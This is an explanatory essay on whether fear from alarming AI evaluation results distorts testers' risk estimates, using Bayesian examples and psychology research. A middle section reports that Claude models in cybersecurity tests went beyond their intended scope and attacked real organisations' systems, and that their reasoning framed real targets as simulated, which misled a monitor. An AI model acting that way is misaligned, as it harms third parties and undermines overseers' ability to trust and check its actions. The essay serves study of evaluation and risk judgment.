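# How emotional exposure to alarming evaluation results affects researchers' risk estimates

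## What do evaluators see, and what would a well-calibrated response to it be?

People who test advanced AI systems sometimes see them do frightening things. Governments, employers and journalists then ask these people how dangerous the systems are, and their answers carry weight because so few others have seen the evidence first-hand. Being frightened could plausibly make those answers more accurate or less accurate. Someone who has watched a model work its way through a computer network knows things that a reader of the summary doesn't. But a vivid scene can also seem like much stronger evidence than it is, and someone who sees such scenes every week may stop reacting to them.

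Psychologists have run many experiments on emotion and risk, and researchers have followed content moderators, security staff and other professionals who encounter disturbing material at work. There is little direct evidence about people who test AI. Nobody appears to have published a study that recorded their risk estimates before and after an alarming result and then compared both with what happened. Much of the case therefore rests on analogy with this other research. Judging whether fear has distorted an estimate also requires knowing what estimate the evidence supports.

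### What evaluators do, and what alarms them

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. Red-teaming means testing a system by acting as an adversary who tries to make it fail or cause harm. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, trace the word to American war games during the Cold War, in which some military personnel played the Soviet enemy. The practice spread to computer security, and AI companies adopted it from that field. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), developers use evaluations of dangerous capabilities to determine whether a model needs safeguards, and red-teaming to determine whether the safeguards are good enough.

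"Evaluator" here means anyone who runs or reads such tests first-hand. Gillespie and colleagues mention evaluators as varied as full-time security specialists, the more than 50 outside experts whom OpenAI recruited to test GPT-4, several hundred untrained crowdworkers whom Anthropic asked to make a chatbot behave badly, and over 2,000 volunteers at a 2023 hacking conference.

Three kinds of results tend to alarm evaluators, and one is a dangerous capability. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, built a simulated company network that an attacker needs 32 steps to take over, and estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours to do it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

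Evaluators also see harmful content. Red-teamers provoke models into producing material such as graphic violence, hate speech, sexual content and encouragement of self-harm, and then have to read it. A single output can be hard to forget, but it shows only that the model will produce such material when somebody works to extract it.

In the remaining kind of result, a model acts against its instructions or beyond what its operators meant to allow. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' computer systems during security tests. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access, and in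 seven runs they attacked real systems. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

Anthropic's interpretation of the incidents changed within six weeks. In July, its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three of the four as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models' written reasoning treated the internet as part of the simulation. By September, Anthropic had concluded that this reasoning was biased, because the models had explained away considerable evidence that the targets were real, and that they had pursued the task recklessly. It still found no concealment and no goals beyond the assigned exercise. An evaluator who read the transcripts in July, whether badly frightened or unconcerned, was therefore reacting to incidents whose meaning Anthropic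 itself had not settled.

### Three estimates that people confuse

A risk estimate is a stated probability that a given harm will occur within a given time. "This is terrifying" and "AI is 20% dangerous" are not risk estimates. People discussing test results tend to conflate three questions: what the model can do, whether harm will follow this year, and whether AI will ever cause a catastrophe.

AISI's figure of 3 in 10 measures what the model can do under test conditions. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI declined to conclude that the model could attack a well-defended system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, uses the term "evaluation gap" for the general problem that performance in pre-release tests does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real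 world.

The numbers are quite different for harm within a year. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about the chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median specialist put it at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI models reached several worrying capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. That fivefold increase is serious, but even in the worrying case the median specialist put the odds against such an epidemic in a given year at about 65 to 1.

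A single test result bears on only a small part of what determines the risk of catastrophe. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts estimated the likelihood of catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030 under business as usual. Their mean estimates were 16.6% for harm from competition between developers or states, and 21.5% for harm from AI capabilities that could cause mass harm through malicious use, misalignment or malfunction. These figures depend on politics, economics and several years of future models.

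A tester who has just watched a model complete an attack has learned a good deal about the model, something about this year's attacks, and very little about the long-run risk of global catastrophe. The model's capability warrants alarm, but the tester can easily come to feel the same alarm about catastrophe.

People also make the opposite mistake. Epoch AI, a research group, reports that some people argued against the alarm over Mythos Preview on the grounds that GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of security benchmarks and its launch led to no cyber catastrophe. The argument does show that capability is not the same as harm, but it is weak evidence that the risk is low, because even someone who had put the chance of a catastrophe after that launch at 2% would have been 98% confident that none would happen.

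### Calibration, and how to score it

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 30% chance, about 30% of them should occur. Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, so a single forecast can't show it. If someone gives an event a 30% chance and it happens, 30% may still have been the right estimate.

The usual way to put a number on accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that didn't. Lower is better. Suppose that 30% of a certain class of events occur, and that a forecaster says 30% every time. In the 30% of cases where the event happens, the gap is 0.7 and its square 0.49. In the other 70% the gap is 0.3 and its square 0.09. The average is

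0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21.

Now suppose a run of upsetting cases leads the same forecaster to say 60% every time:

0.3 × 0.16 + 0.7 × 0.36 = 0.30.

Someone who knew nothing and said 50% to everything would score 0.25, so here the alarmed forecaster does worse than a person who has no opinion. (The forecaster who said 30% was perfectly calibrated but could still improve, by working out which of the events were going to happen. The score rewards that as well.)

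None of this works directly for the events that worry people most. Suppose a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year. In the long run, a forecaster who says 1% will average a Brier score of 0.0099, and one who says 0% will average 0.0100, where lower is better. But the 0% forecaster will have the better score until the first disaster, which takes a century on average. We also have only one history to score, and the worst outcomes might leave nobody to score it. The record is poor even for ordinary damage. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) note in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that data on harm traceable to AI systems are too scarce to check risk models properly.

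There are partial substitutes. Forecasters can answer questions that will resolve soon. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes a randomised trial of whether access to language models helped novices with laboratory work in molecular biology. Before the results came out, the institute collected predictions from 30 superforecasters (people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. It also had them record how each possible result would change their estimates of biological risk. These records can be used to check whether people later changed their estimates as much as they had said they would, which is close to what we would want to know about a frightened evaluator.

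Where harm is common, forecasters can also check their models against yearly totals. Murray and colleagues point out that a model needs review if it implies AI has multiplied annual cyber damage by ten but the yearly figures show no such increase. An absence of events can also set an upper limit on risk estimates, as they say the lack of biological attacks in recent years does. But people who forecast trial results well could still be poor at forecasting catastrophes, and no substitute check can rule that out.

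### How far one result should move an estimate

When the outcome can't be scored, we can still use Bayes' rule to check whether a person changed their mind by the right amount. The rule gives the probability of a hypothesis after a piece of evidence, based on its probability before.

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is reliable at some dangerous task. A reliable model succeeds 90% of the time, and an unreliable one succeeds 5% of the time. The evaluator runs the test once, and the model succeeds. Out of 1,000 models with the same 10% chance of being reliable, about 100 would be reliable, and 90 of those would pass. The other 900 would be unreliable, and 45 of them would pass too. Since 90 of the 135 passing models are reliable, the evaluator should raise the probability that this model is reliable from 10% to about 67%.

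The rule is easier to use with odds:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the result if reliable ÷ chance of the result if unreliable).

The odds before were 1 to 9. Multiplying them by the ratio of 90% to 5%, which is 18, gives odds of 18 to 9, or 2 to 1. The evidence changes the odds only through that ratio, which doesn't include how frightening the transcript was.

Suppose instead that the team ran the test 50 times, and the evaluator hears only that the model succeeded at least once. A reliable model would almost certainly have done so. An unreliable model, with a 5% chance on each try, would also have done so 92% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). The ratio of these probabilities is barely above 1, so the evaluator should raise the estimate only from 10% to about 11%.

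| Number of tries | Chance that an unreliable model succeeds at least once | Estimate after hearing of "a success" (from 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 67% |
| 5 | 23% | 33% |
| 10 | 40% | 22% |
| 50 | 92% | 11% |

The transcript of the successful run could be identical in all four rows.

If the evaluator learns that the full count is one success and 49 failures, the estimated probability that the model succeeds 90% of the time should fall to almost zero, since such a model would almost never fail 49 times in 50. Real results are often less clear-cut. AISI's 3 in 10 fits neither a 90% success rate nor a 5% one, so the evaluator should consider rates in between.

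Testers at AI companies work with numbers of this size. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report that an earlier model, Opus 4.6, turned known browser flaws into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times in the same experiment. A person who read one successful transcript from each model might find them equally alarming and miss the important difference in how often the models succeeded. The team's best-known find, a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system, came from a thousand runs that cost just under $20,000 in total. The run that found it cost less than $50, but the team notes that this figure "only makes sense with full hindsight".

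A model that succeeds only once in 50 attempts is still dangerous if each attempt costs little and failures go unnoticed, because an attacker can also try a thousand times. It would be wrong to dismiss the success because the other 49 attempts failed. One success in 50 is strong evidence that someone with a modest budget can eventually get the model to do this, which is a different claim from saying that the model does it reliably. An evaluator has to decide which claim the estimate is about before looking at the transcript, and also whether a real target would give an attacker 50 unnoticed attempts.

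The conditions of a test matter as much as the number of bad outcomes. In July Anthropic reported that six of the 141,006 runs it had reviewed ended in a break-in, or about one in 23,500. In September it built a scenario that recreated elements of the incidents, and Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. Neither figure is a general rate, because most of the original runs probably never put a model in the same position, and in the recreated scenario an automated auditor was actively trying to draw out bad behaviour. An evaluator thinking about the same set of incidents could have either number in mind.

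Bayes' rule also implies that a fully expected result should not change an evaluator's estimate, however unpleasant the result is to watch. More generally, the possible increases and decreases must balance when weighted by their probabilities. In the example, the model had a 13.5% chance of passing, which would raise the estimate to 67%, and an 86.5% chance of failing, which would lower it to about 1%. The weighted average is exactly 10%, the evaluator's starting estimate. So people who raise their estimates after every alarming result and never lower them after a dull one are making a mistake, even if each increase looks reasonable.

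In practice a dull result should lower the estimate by less than it does in the example, because the testers may have failed to bring out a capability the model has. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability. Mythos Preview could not complete AISI's other simulated network at first, but AISI later reported that a newer version of the same model solved it in 3 of 10 attempts.

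Repeated demonstrations add less evidence when they aren't independent. Two independent successes in the example would raise the estimate from 10% to 67% and then to 97%. But if the second success only repeats the trick that worked the first time, it was bound to happen, and the estimate should stay at 67%. The Claude incidents are partly of this sort. Four of the seven runs repeated one exercise and attacked the same target. All seven took place in exercises built by the same outside partner, under the same false statement that there was no internet access. Reading seven transcripts is more upsetting than reading one, but these seven don't amount to seven separate pieces of evidence.

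### From capability to harm

Suppose the evaluator has done all this correctly and is 67% confident that the model is reliable at the dangerous task. That estimate covers only the model's capability. For harm to occur, someone must also try to misuse the model and succeed against real defences. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) multiplies three probabilities: that the capability exists, that someone misuses it if it exists, and that harm follows if they do. The idea comes from nuclear and aerospace engineering, where analysts split a rare disaster into steps because each step is easier to judge than the whole. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop, also calls for a separate probability at every step from hazard to harm.

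With made-up numbers, say there is a 5% chance that someone makes a serious attempt this year and a 10% chance that the attempt succeeds. Then

0.67 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.33%.

Before the test, the same calculation, with 10% in place of 67%, gave a risk of 0.05%. The risk has therefore risen nearly sevenfold but is still a third of one percent. Someone who hears only about the increase may be too alarmed, and someone who hears only the current figure may dismiss it. For a large enough disaster, a third of one percent is a serious risk.

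The later steps should not be held fixed, however, because a more capable model may attract more attackers as well as help each of them. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models of cyberattack and estimated AI's effect on the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage. No single factor accounted for most of the effect. Their estimates are tentative, and they advise against using the exact figures for decisions, but adjusting only one factor when several rise will understate the loss whatever the figures are. If there are 100 attacks a year, 2% succeed and each success costs $1 million, the expected loss is $2 million. If AI raises the number of attacks to 150 and the success rate to 3%, the expected loss is $4.5 million. Adjusting only the success rate would give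 $3 million.

The same calculation also needs a baseline. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) defines the harm AI adds as the difference between the harm with AI and the harm that would have happened anyway. Someone who has spent a month studying AI-assisted attacks, and no time studying ordinary ones, can easily attribute the whole $4.5 million to AI.

For a model that oversteps its instructions, the steps that lead to harm are different. The situation that brought out the behaviour has to arise in ordinary use, and the safeguards have to fail. The Claude models in the incidents ran without the protections that ship with released versions. Anthropic later found that its security classifiers would have blocked all three incidents it had studied in depth. One of its other monitors would probably have missed the most serious one, because the model's written reasoning misled it by describing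 the environment as simulated. That should make an evaluator less sure about the safeguards in general, so in this case the alarming result is evidence about more than one step.

### Where fear enters

Affect is psychologists' term for the good or bad feeling, such as fear, that accompanies a thought or perception. Integral affect comes from the thing a person is judging. For example, an evaluator feels sick reading a transcript of a model attacking a hospital network, then estimates the risk of such attacks. Incidental affect comes from something else and carries over into the judgment, as when the same evaluator spends the morning looking at violent images and the afternoon estimating the risk of cyberattacks.

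Incidental affect should not change the estimate at all. The morning's images contain no information about cyberattacks, so any change they cause in the estimate is error. Integral affect is harder to judge because it responds to the evidence. More dangerous results are often more frightening, and an evaluator who pays attention to the fear may notice something that a calmer colleague skips. But the evaluator can then count the same evidence twice. An evaluator who has already moved from 10% to 67% because the model succeeded has no further reason to go to 90% because the success was horrible to watch.

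Fear also depends on what is on the screen, which leaves out much of what should determine how far an evaluator updates: how many times the team ran the test, whether the result was already expected, whether it repeats an earlier one, and how many steps lie between the model and a victim. Two evaluators could read the same transcript of a success, feel the same fear, and both raise their estimates from 10% to 30%. If the first knows that the test was run only once, and the second knows only that at least one of 50 tries succeeded, then the first has reacted too little and the second far too much.

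Experiments can show that frightened people give higher risk estimates, and forecasting records can show whose estimates came closer to what happened. But we can't tell whether an estimate is accurate just from how high it is. To judge a frightened evaluator's estimate, we need to compare it with the one that the same evaluation result would support if weighed fairly. The frightened evaluator's estimate may be higher than the evidence warrants, or it may still be too low.

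## Does fear raise estimates of how likely harm is?

In most experiments, fear raises estimates of how likely harm is, although the size of the effect varies and some of the best-known experiments measured something other than a stated probability. The participants were mostly students and members of the public, who were asked about cancers, terrorism, nuclear power and spiders. None of them tested AI systems, and professionals may react differently. But an experimenter can give two groups the same evidence and frighten only one of them, which is hard to arrange inside an AI company. This is the cleanest way to find out whether a feeling by itself changes an estimate.

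### One death in a newspaper

In *Affect, Generalization, and the Perception of Risk* (1983), the psychologists Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky had participants read a short newspaper report of one person's death and then estimate how many people die each year from various causes. These participants gave higher estimates than people who hadn't read such a report. The increase wasn't largest for the cause of death in the story, contrary to what Johnson and Tversky expected. A report of a fatal stabbing raised estimates for homicide no more than for natural hazards.

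Reading about a stabbing raised people's estimates of deaths from floods as well as homicide, so the information in the story can't fully explain the increase. Someone who thinks 10,000 people a year die by homicide learns of one death, which could raise the total to 10,001 at most. The story might also remind them of other murders, or make murder seem more common than they had supposed. That would justify some increase in their estimate for homicide, but none for floods. The story's effect on their mood is the obvious alternative explanation.

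A happy story lowered all the estimates. *Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001) lists the experiment among many in which people in good moods judged optimistically and people in bad moods pessimistically. Two groups with the same information gave different estimates, so at least one group was wrong, possibly the cheerful one. Finding out which requires comparing their estimates with the actual death figures.

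An AI company could run the same check on its own staff. If reading violent output raised a red-teamer's estimates of the risk of laboratory accidents and financial fraud as well, that would suggest mood was affecting the estimates. A rise only in the estimate for violent output might instead reflect something the red-teamer learned from the reading.

### Feeling as a shortcut

One explanation is that people often judge how risky something is by how they feel about it, because that is quicker than weighing the evidence. Psychologists call this the affect heuristic. In 2000, Melissa Finucane and colleagues tested a prediction that follows from it. If people judge both risk and usefulness by the same feeling, then bad news about a technology's risks should also make it seem less useful, and good news about its usefulness should make it seem safer. In practice, dangerous things are often useful,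 since people tend to put up with them only when they get something in return. Finucane and colleagues still found the predicted pattern, and it was stronger when people had to answer quickly.

*Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2022) repeated the main experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives from 1 to 10. They then read a passage about either the risks or the benefits, and rated both again. The experiment tested whether reading about risks changed people's ratings of benefits, and whether reading about benefits changed their ratings of risks.

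| What the passage said | Predicted effect on the other rating | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| The risks are high | Benefits fall | −1.01 |
| The risks are low | Benefits rise | +0.74 |
| The benefits are high | Risks fall | −0.62 |
| The benefits are low | Risks rise | −0.14 |

The first three rows came out as predicted, and the overall negative relationship was at least as strong as in the original. The fourth row did not, and it matters most here because it is the only one in which a bad feeling was expected to raise a risk rating. People who read that a technology was less useful than they had thought lowered their ratings of its usefulness but did not rate it as more dangerous. Efendic and colleagues suggest that news of low benefits may not upset people much, or that people realise useless technologies are seldom very dangerous. Either could be true, but the replication gives better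 support for the idea that good feelings lower risk ratings than for the idea that bad feelings raise them.

They also acknowledge that neither their experiment nor the original showed that feeling connects the risk and benefit ratings. A person could reason, without any emotion, that a technology with so many benefits must have passed some safety checks. The American participants also reported how pleasant they felt, and the link between risks and benefits was stronger in those who felt better. Earlier researchers, however, had found that putting people in a bad mood strengthened the link. Few people in the new sample felt bad, so it can't settle how mood affects the link.

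### When the probability drops out

Loewenstein and colleagues proposed a broader theory, the risk-as-feelings hypothesis. It holds that people assess how likely a danger is and how bad it would be, and at the same time have a feeling about it. The feeling depends on things that have little effect on the assessment, such as how vividly people can picture the outcome, how soon it might come and whether it has happened to them before. When the feeling and the assessment conflict, people often act on the feeling.

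The probability of harm has little influence on how afraid people feel. Loewenstein and colleagues review a series of laboratory studies in which participants sat through a countdown that might end in a painful electric shock. Stronger shocks produced more arousal, measured by heart rate and skin conductance, but the chance of receiving the shock made no difference unless it was zero. A likely explanation is that people react to a mental picture of the shock, which is the same whether the chance is 5% or 50%.

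Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee told people how likely a bad outcome was and asked for the most they would pay to avoid it.

| Outcome to avoid | Payment at a 1% chance | Payment at a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| A brief but painful electric shock | $7 | $10 |

People offered $10 to avoid a nearly certain shock and $7 to avoid a 1% chance of one, when a proportionate offer would have been about ten cents. At a 1% chance, they offered seven times as much to avoid the shock as to avoid losing $20, but at 99% they offered only about half as much. They also overpaid to avoid a 1% chance of losing the money, but those offers changed much more with the probability.

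The experimenters told participants the probabilities, so nobody in this experiment overestimated them. But the probabilities had almost no influence on what participants would pay. An evaluator could likewise correctly estimate the risk of some disaster at 0.3% and still recommend a response that would make sense at 30%. In another study that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, the prices people would pay for risky investments varied with the probabilities, but their ratings of how worried they would feel hardly did. So an evaluator who says how worried they are may be telling us very little about how likely the harm is.

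Fear seems to rise most when something impossible becomes possible. Kip Viscusi and Wesley Magat found that people would pay considerably more to cut an insect spray's poisoning risk from 5 in 10,000 to zero than from 15 in 10,000 to 5 in 10,000, even though the second cut is twice as large. AI evaluations produce many rises from zero, such as Claude Mythos Preview's rise from zero to 3 in 10 on AISI's simulated network. A later rise to 6 in 10 would be just as large but would probably frighten people less.

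Emotion is more likely to affect a risk estimate when nobody supplies a figure. Robin Hogarth and Howard Kunreuther found that people deciding whether to buy a warranty didn't think about the probability of a breakdown unless the researchers told them what it was. They talked about peace of mind instead. Evaluators estimating the chance of an AI disaster are in a harder position because there is no known rate of such disasters to look up.

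### Fear and anger after September 11

Lerner and Keltner (2001), in *Fear, anger, and risk*, found that fearful people made pessimistic risk estimates and angry people made optimistic ones. The angry people's estimates were closer to those of happy people than to those of fearful people. Anger is unpleasant too, so a bad mood does not by itself raise risk estimates. Lerner and Keltner (2000) had proposed that each emotion leads people to interpret new situations the way they interpreted the one that caused it. Fear comes with uncertainty and a lack of control, so a frightened person sees other dangers as unpredictable and hard to prevent, whereas anger comes with certainty and a sense of control.

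After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the researchers could test this on a danger that people cared about. Schneier on Security's *Security Perception* (2008) quotes Lerner's explanation that participants in the national study, unlike those in the laboratory, had strong feelings and a great deal of information about the subject. That makes them more like AI evaluators than the readers of Johnson and Tversky's stories were.

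Lerner, Gonzalez and colleagues surveyed a nationally representative sample of 973 Americans in November 2001 for *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism* (2003). Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues describe the procedure in *Judged Terror Risk and Proximity to the World Trade Center* (2003). The researchers randomly assigned each person to write about what made them most afraid, angry or sad about the September 11 attacks, then showed them a picture and played them a clip chosen to strengthen that emotion. The fear group's material warned about anthrax and bioterrorism, the anger group's featured people celebrating the attacks, and the sadness group's featured a pregnant widow in mourning. Everyone then estimated the chances of eight events in the next 12 months. Five involved terrorism, such as being hurt in an attack, and three were routine, such as catching flu.

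In the experiment, fear raised people's estimates of how likely harm was, and anger lowered them. The same was true of fear and anger that people already felt before the experiment. Women gave higher estimates than men, and differences in emotion accounted for 60 to 80% of that gap.

Random assignment is important here because people who think an attack is likely have good reason to be afraid, so a survey that found fear and high estimates together would not show which caused the other. *On the relationship between personal experience, affect and risk perception*, a study of climate change, points out that much of this research assumes that feelings drive perceptions of risk and not the other way round. The experiment still has two weaknesses. It seems to have had no neutral group, so the difference between frightened and angry people is well established, but how much either group differs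 from calm people is not. The fear clip also contained information. Someone who has just heard a warning about anthrax might reasonably think more about anthrax, and one of the eight events was taking antibiotics for it.

If the result carries over to AI testing, two evaluators who are equally upset by the same transcript could shift their risk estimates in opposite directions. One frightened of the model would give a higher estimate, while one furious with the company for its carelessness might give a lower one.

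According to The Washington Post's *More Afraid Than We Should Be* (2003), people in the survey estimated a 20% chance that a terrorist attack would directly affect them in the next year, and a 48% chance that one would affect the average American. The September 11 attacks killed nearly 3,000 people in a country of about 285 million, or roughly one in 95,000. Attacks on that scale every month for a year would have killed about one American in 8,000, and no such year followed. Even allowing for injuries and loose readings of the question, 20% was far too high.

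The two figures are also inconsistent. In a representative sample, people's average estimate of their own risk should match their estimate for the average American, but here the estimate for the average American was more than double. Fischhoff and colleagues note that most people think themselves safer than average, and hundreds of studies have found the same with other risks. Estimates therefore depend considerably on whose risk people are asked about.

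The estimates were so inflated that lowering them for any reason would have made them more accurate. Anger probably did this without improving people's reasoning. It would have made people less accurate about a danger they were underestimating, so the experiment gives no grounds for preferring angry forecasters.

People living within 100 miles of the World Trade Center gave somewhat higher estimates for terrorism but not for routine risks such as flu or violent crime. This effect differed from that of a sad newspaper story, and looks more like a belief about where terrorists strike, which may have been sensible, than a general mood. But the relationship was weak (a correlation of about −0.1 with distance) and appeared only among men, adults, white people and Republicans.

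A year later, Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues (2005) returned to members of the same sample for *Evolving Judgments of Terror Risks*. They again made some people afraid and others angry, and fear again raised estimates while anger lowered them. People's estimates had changed over the year in line with their experiences, but they didn't realise it and misremembered their 2001 estimates, an error psychologists call hindsight bias. Fischhoff advised consulting historical records rather than memory when judging past decisions (Medical News Today, 2005). An evaluator who says "I always thought it would do this" may be making the same mistake, and nobody can check without a dated estimate.

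Alarm also fades. *Evolving Risk Perceptions About Near-Miss Terrorist Events* reports a field study and two laboratory experiments in which people perceived less risk as time passed after an attack that had nearly succeeded. Some decline is reasonable, because each month without an attack is slight evidence of safety. But part of the decline occurred because the attack came to seem less close to succeeding, and the passage of time doesn't change how close it was.

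### Memory as a rival explanation

An alarming transcript is easy to remember as well as frightening, and it may raise risk estimates through memory rather than fear. Under the availability heuristic, people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Someone who has just read about a break-in can easily recall an example, and so can overestimate how often break-ins happen without feeling afraid.

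Pachur, Hertwig and Steinmann (2012), in *How Do People Judge Risks*, compared how well memory and feeling predict people's judgments of risk. They showed 33 Swiss students every possible pair from a list of 24 cancers and asked which of the two killed more people in Switzerland. The students also reported how many people they knew who had died of each cancer, and rated each cancer on features associated with dread, such as how fatal or uncontrollable it seemed. The researchers then tested one rule that predicted the student would pick the cancer with more remembered deaths, and another that predicted the student would pick the cancer they dreaded more. Where both rules gave a prediction, the memory rule correctly predicted 74.0% of answers and the dread rule 54.4%, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

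A second study asked 85 students about 41 causes of death, from fireworks to heart disease. When the question was about how many people die, memory again predicted the answers better than dread did, but by a smaller margin (81.5% against 76.7%). The two did about equally well when the question was how much the government should spend to save one person from each cause, or which cause carried the higher "risk of dying from it". So people rely on memory when asked how many people die, but also draw on their feelings when asked about risk or the worth of a life.

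Remembered deaths also predicted the correct answers better than dread did. Among the cancers, picking the one with more remembered deaths was right a little over 70% of the time, while picking the more dreaded one was right just under half the time. On the mixed list, dread was right about 77% of the time, but memory still did better. When Pachur and colleagues added cases remembered from news, films and novels to the deaths that students knew of personally, the memory rule became worse at both predicting the students' answers and finding the correct ones.

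These studies measured memories and feelings without changing either, so they can't prove that memory caused the answers. In later experiments, published in 2021, Efendić manipulated both and found that changing what people recalled affected their risk judgements more than changing their feelings did.

Fear may affect risk estimates in a way that Pachur and colleagues' test would miss. They asked which of two causes of death was more common, so a bad mood that doubled a student's estimate for every cause wouldn't change the answers. Johnson and Tversky found roughly this effect. Memory can't easily explain it, because a story about a stabbing doesn't help anyone remember a flood. Memory may have more influence than mood on which dangers seem most common, and less on how high the estimates are overall.

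Students also often couldn't use remembered deaths to choose between two cancers. They knew of different numbers of deaths for only about a quarter of the pairs, while their dread differed for almost two-thirds. In the second study, about 35% of students, the largest group, behaved as if they relied on remembered deaths first and turned to dread when those didn't give an answer. Another 32% seemed to combine the two.

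Evaluators face both problems. Nobody knows anyone who has died in an AI catastrophe, so evaluators have no cases to count when they estimate its likelihood, and they may base the estimate on dread instead. They have plenty of cases of ordinary misuse to count, but these are a poor sample. Counting remembered cases worked fairly well for the Swiss students because the deaths among a student's family and friends are a rough cross-section of how people die. It would mislead even a calm red-teamer, who remembers transcripts that exist because somebody was trying to make the model fail.

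### How large the effect is, and where it acts

In 2020 Shelby Wake, Jolie Wormwood and Ajay Satpute published a meta-analysis that pooled many studies and found a small to moderate average relationship between fear or anxiety and caution. Results varied widely between studies, for reasons they couldn't fully explain. They counted both avoiding risky choices and giving higher risk estimates as caution, so their average doesn't measure how far fear shifts a stated probability. With an effect of that size, many frightened people will still give lower estimates than many calm ones. Knowing that an evaluator is scared is therefore little help in predicting their estimate, and even less in correcting it.

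Fear may also affect some parts of a risk estimate more than others. Hengen and Alpers (2019), in *What's the Risk*, surveyed 630 people about spiders, snakes and everyday worries. They asked separately how likely people were to encounter each thing and how likely a bad outcome was if they did. More fearful people did not give higher estimates of meeting a spider, but they thought a bad outcome was more likely if they met one. They also gave higher estimates of bad outcomes for the other dangers in the survey, though the increase was largest for whatever they particularly feared.

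Hengen and Alpers call this overestimation, although the survey compared fearful people's estimates with those of less fearful people, not with records of spider bites. In some laboratory experiments the true rate is known, because the experimenter decides how often a shock follows each picture. Socially anxious people in one such experiment overestimated how often shocks followed angry faces, compared with happy or neutral ones. But an earlier questionnaire study found that patients with anxiety disorders judged risks about as accurately as other people. Both groups overestimated rare dangers and underestimated common ones.

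The difference between encountering a danger and being harmed by it resembles the difference between a model's capability and the harm that might follow. If AI evaluators resemble people who are afraid of spiders, fear would have little effect on their estimates of a model's success rate and more effect on their estimates of the resulting harm, where they have the least data to correct them. Nobody seems to have tested this.

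### Alarm passed from person to person

Most people who worry about an evaluation result have read only a summary of it, or somebody's reaction to a summary. *Bad News Has Wings* (Jagiello and Hills, 2018) studied what happens to information about a danger as it passes along a chain of people. The first person in each chain read four articles that contained 21 positive and 21 negative statements, then wrote a message for the next person. That person read only the message and wrote another, and so on for eight steps. Seven chains discussed nuclear energy, which people tend to dread, and seven discussed food additives, which they dread less. The study had 154 participants.

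The messages became more negative as they passed along the chains, though the change was statistically clear only for nuclear energy and not for food additives. Across the chains, 74% of the statements about nuclear energy were negative, compared with 65% of those about food additives. Jagiello and Hills conclude that dread speeds up the shift, but their evidence for this is thin because the change along the chain did not differ significantly between the two topics. Readers raised their ratings of the danger by an average of 13 points on a 100-point scale, and by about the same amount for each topic.

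People whose messages contained more bad news raised their ratings more. Those who said they already knew a lot about the subject changed their minds less, but knowledge did less to keep people from passing the bad news on. In the nuclear chains, people who knew more didn't write significantly less negative messages.

At the sixth step, the researchers split each chain into two branches. In one, the next person read only the incoming message. In the other, that person also received the four original articles. People who received the articles distorted statements at a rate of 20%, compared with 61% in the other branch, and their messages contained more new material. But their messages about nuclear energy were still more negative than those at the start of the chain, and not significantly less negative than those in the other branch. With only seven nuclear chains, Jagiello and Hills could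 have missed a modest reduction in negativity. If the same thing happens with AI, sending the full test report along with an alarming summary would correct many of the errors in what people repeat but leave the overall message nearly as alarming.

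## Are experts affected by alarming cases in their own work?

Doctors and intelligence officials also react to alarming cases in their own work, so training and experience don't remove the effect that psychologists found in students. The doctors' reactions were mostly modest, though, and researchers usually recorded what the doctors did, not how likely they thought harm was. Some reactions are reasonable, because a doctor who sees a drug injure a patient learns something about the drug, though it is hard to work out how much.

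### The same risk in two wordings

Forensic clinicians, the psychologists and psychiatrists who work on legal cases, often judge whether a patient will become violent after leaving hospital. In *Violence risk assessment and risk communication*, Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000) gave clinicians the same risk either as a probability, such as 20%, or as a frequency, such as 2 out of 10. Clinicians who read the frequency thought the patient much more dangerous. They were also more likely to keep the patient in hospital, according to a follow-up study, *Communicating Violence Risk*. Turtl, a software company that summarises the experiment, reports that twice as many clinicians refused to discharge the patient when they read "20 out of 100" instead of "20%".

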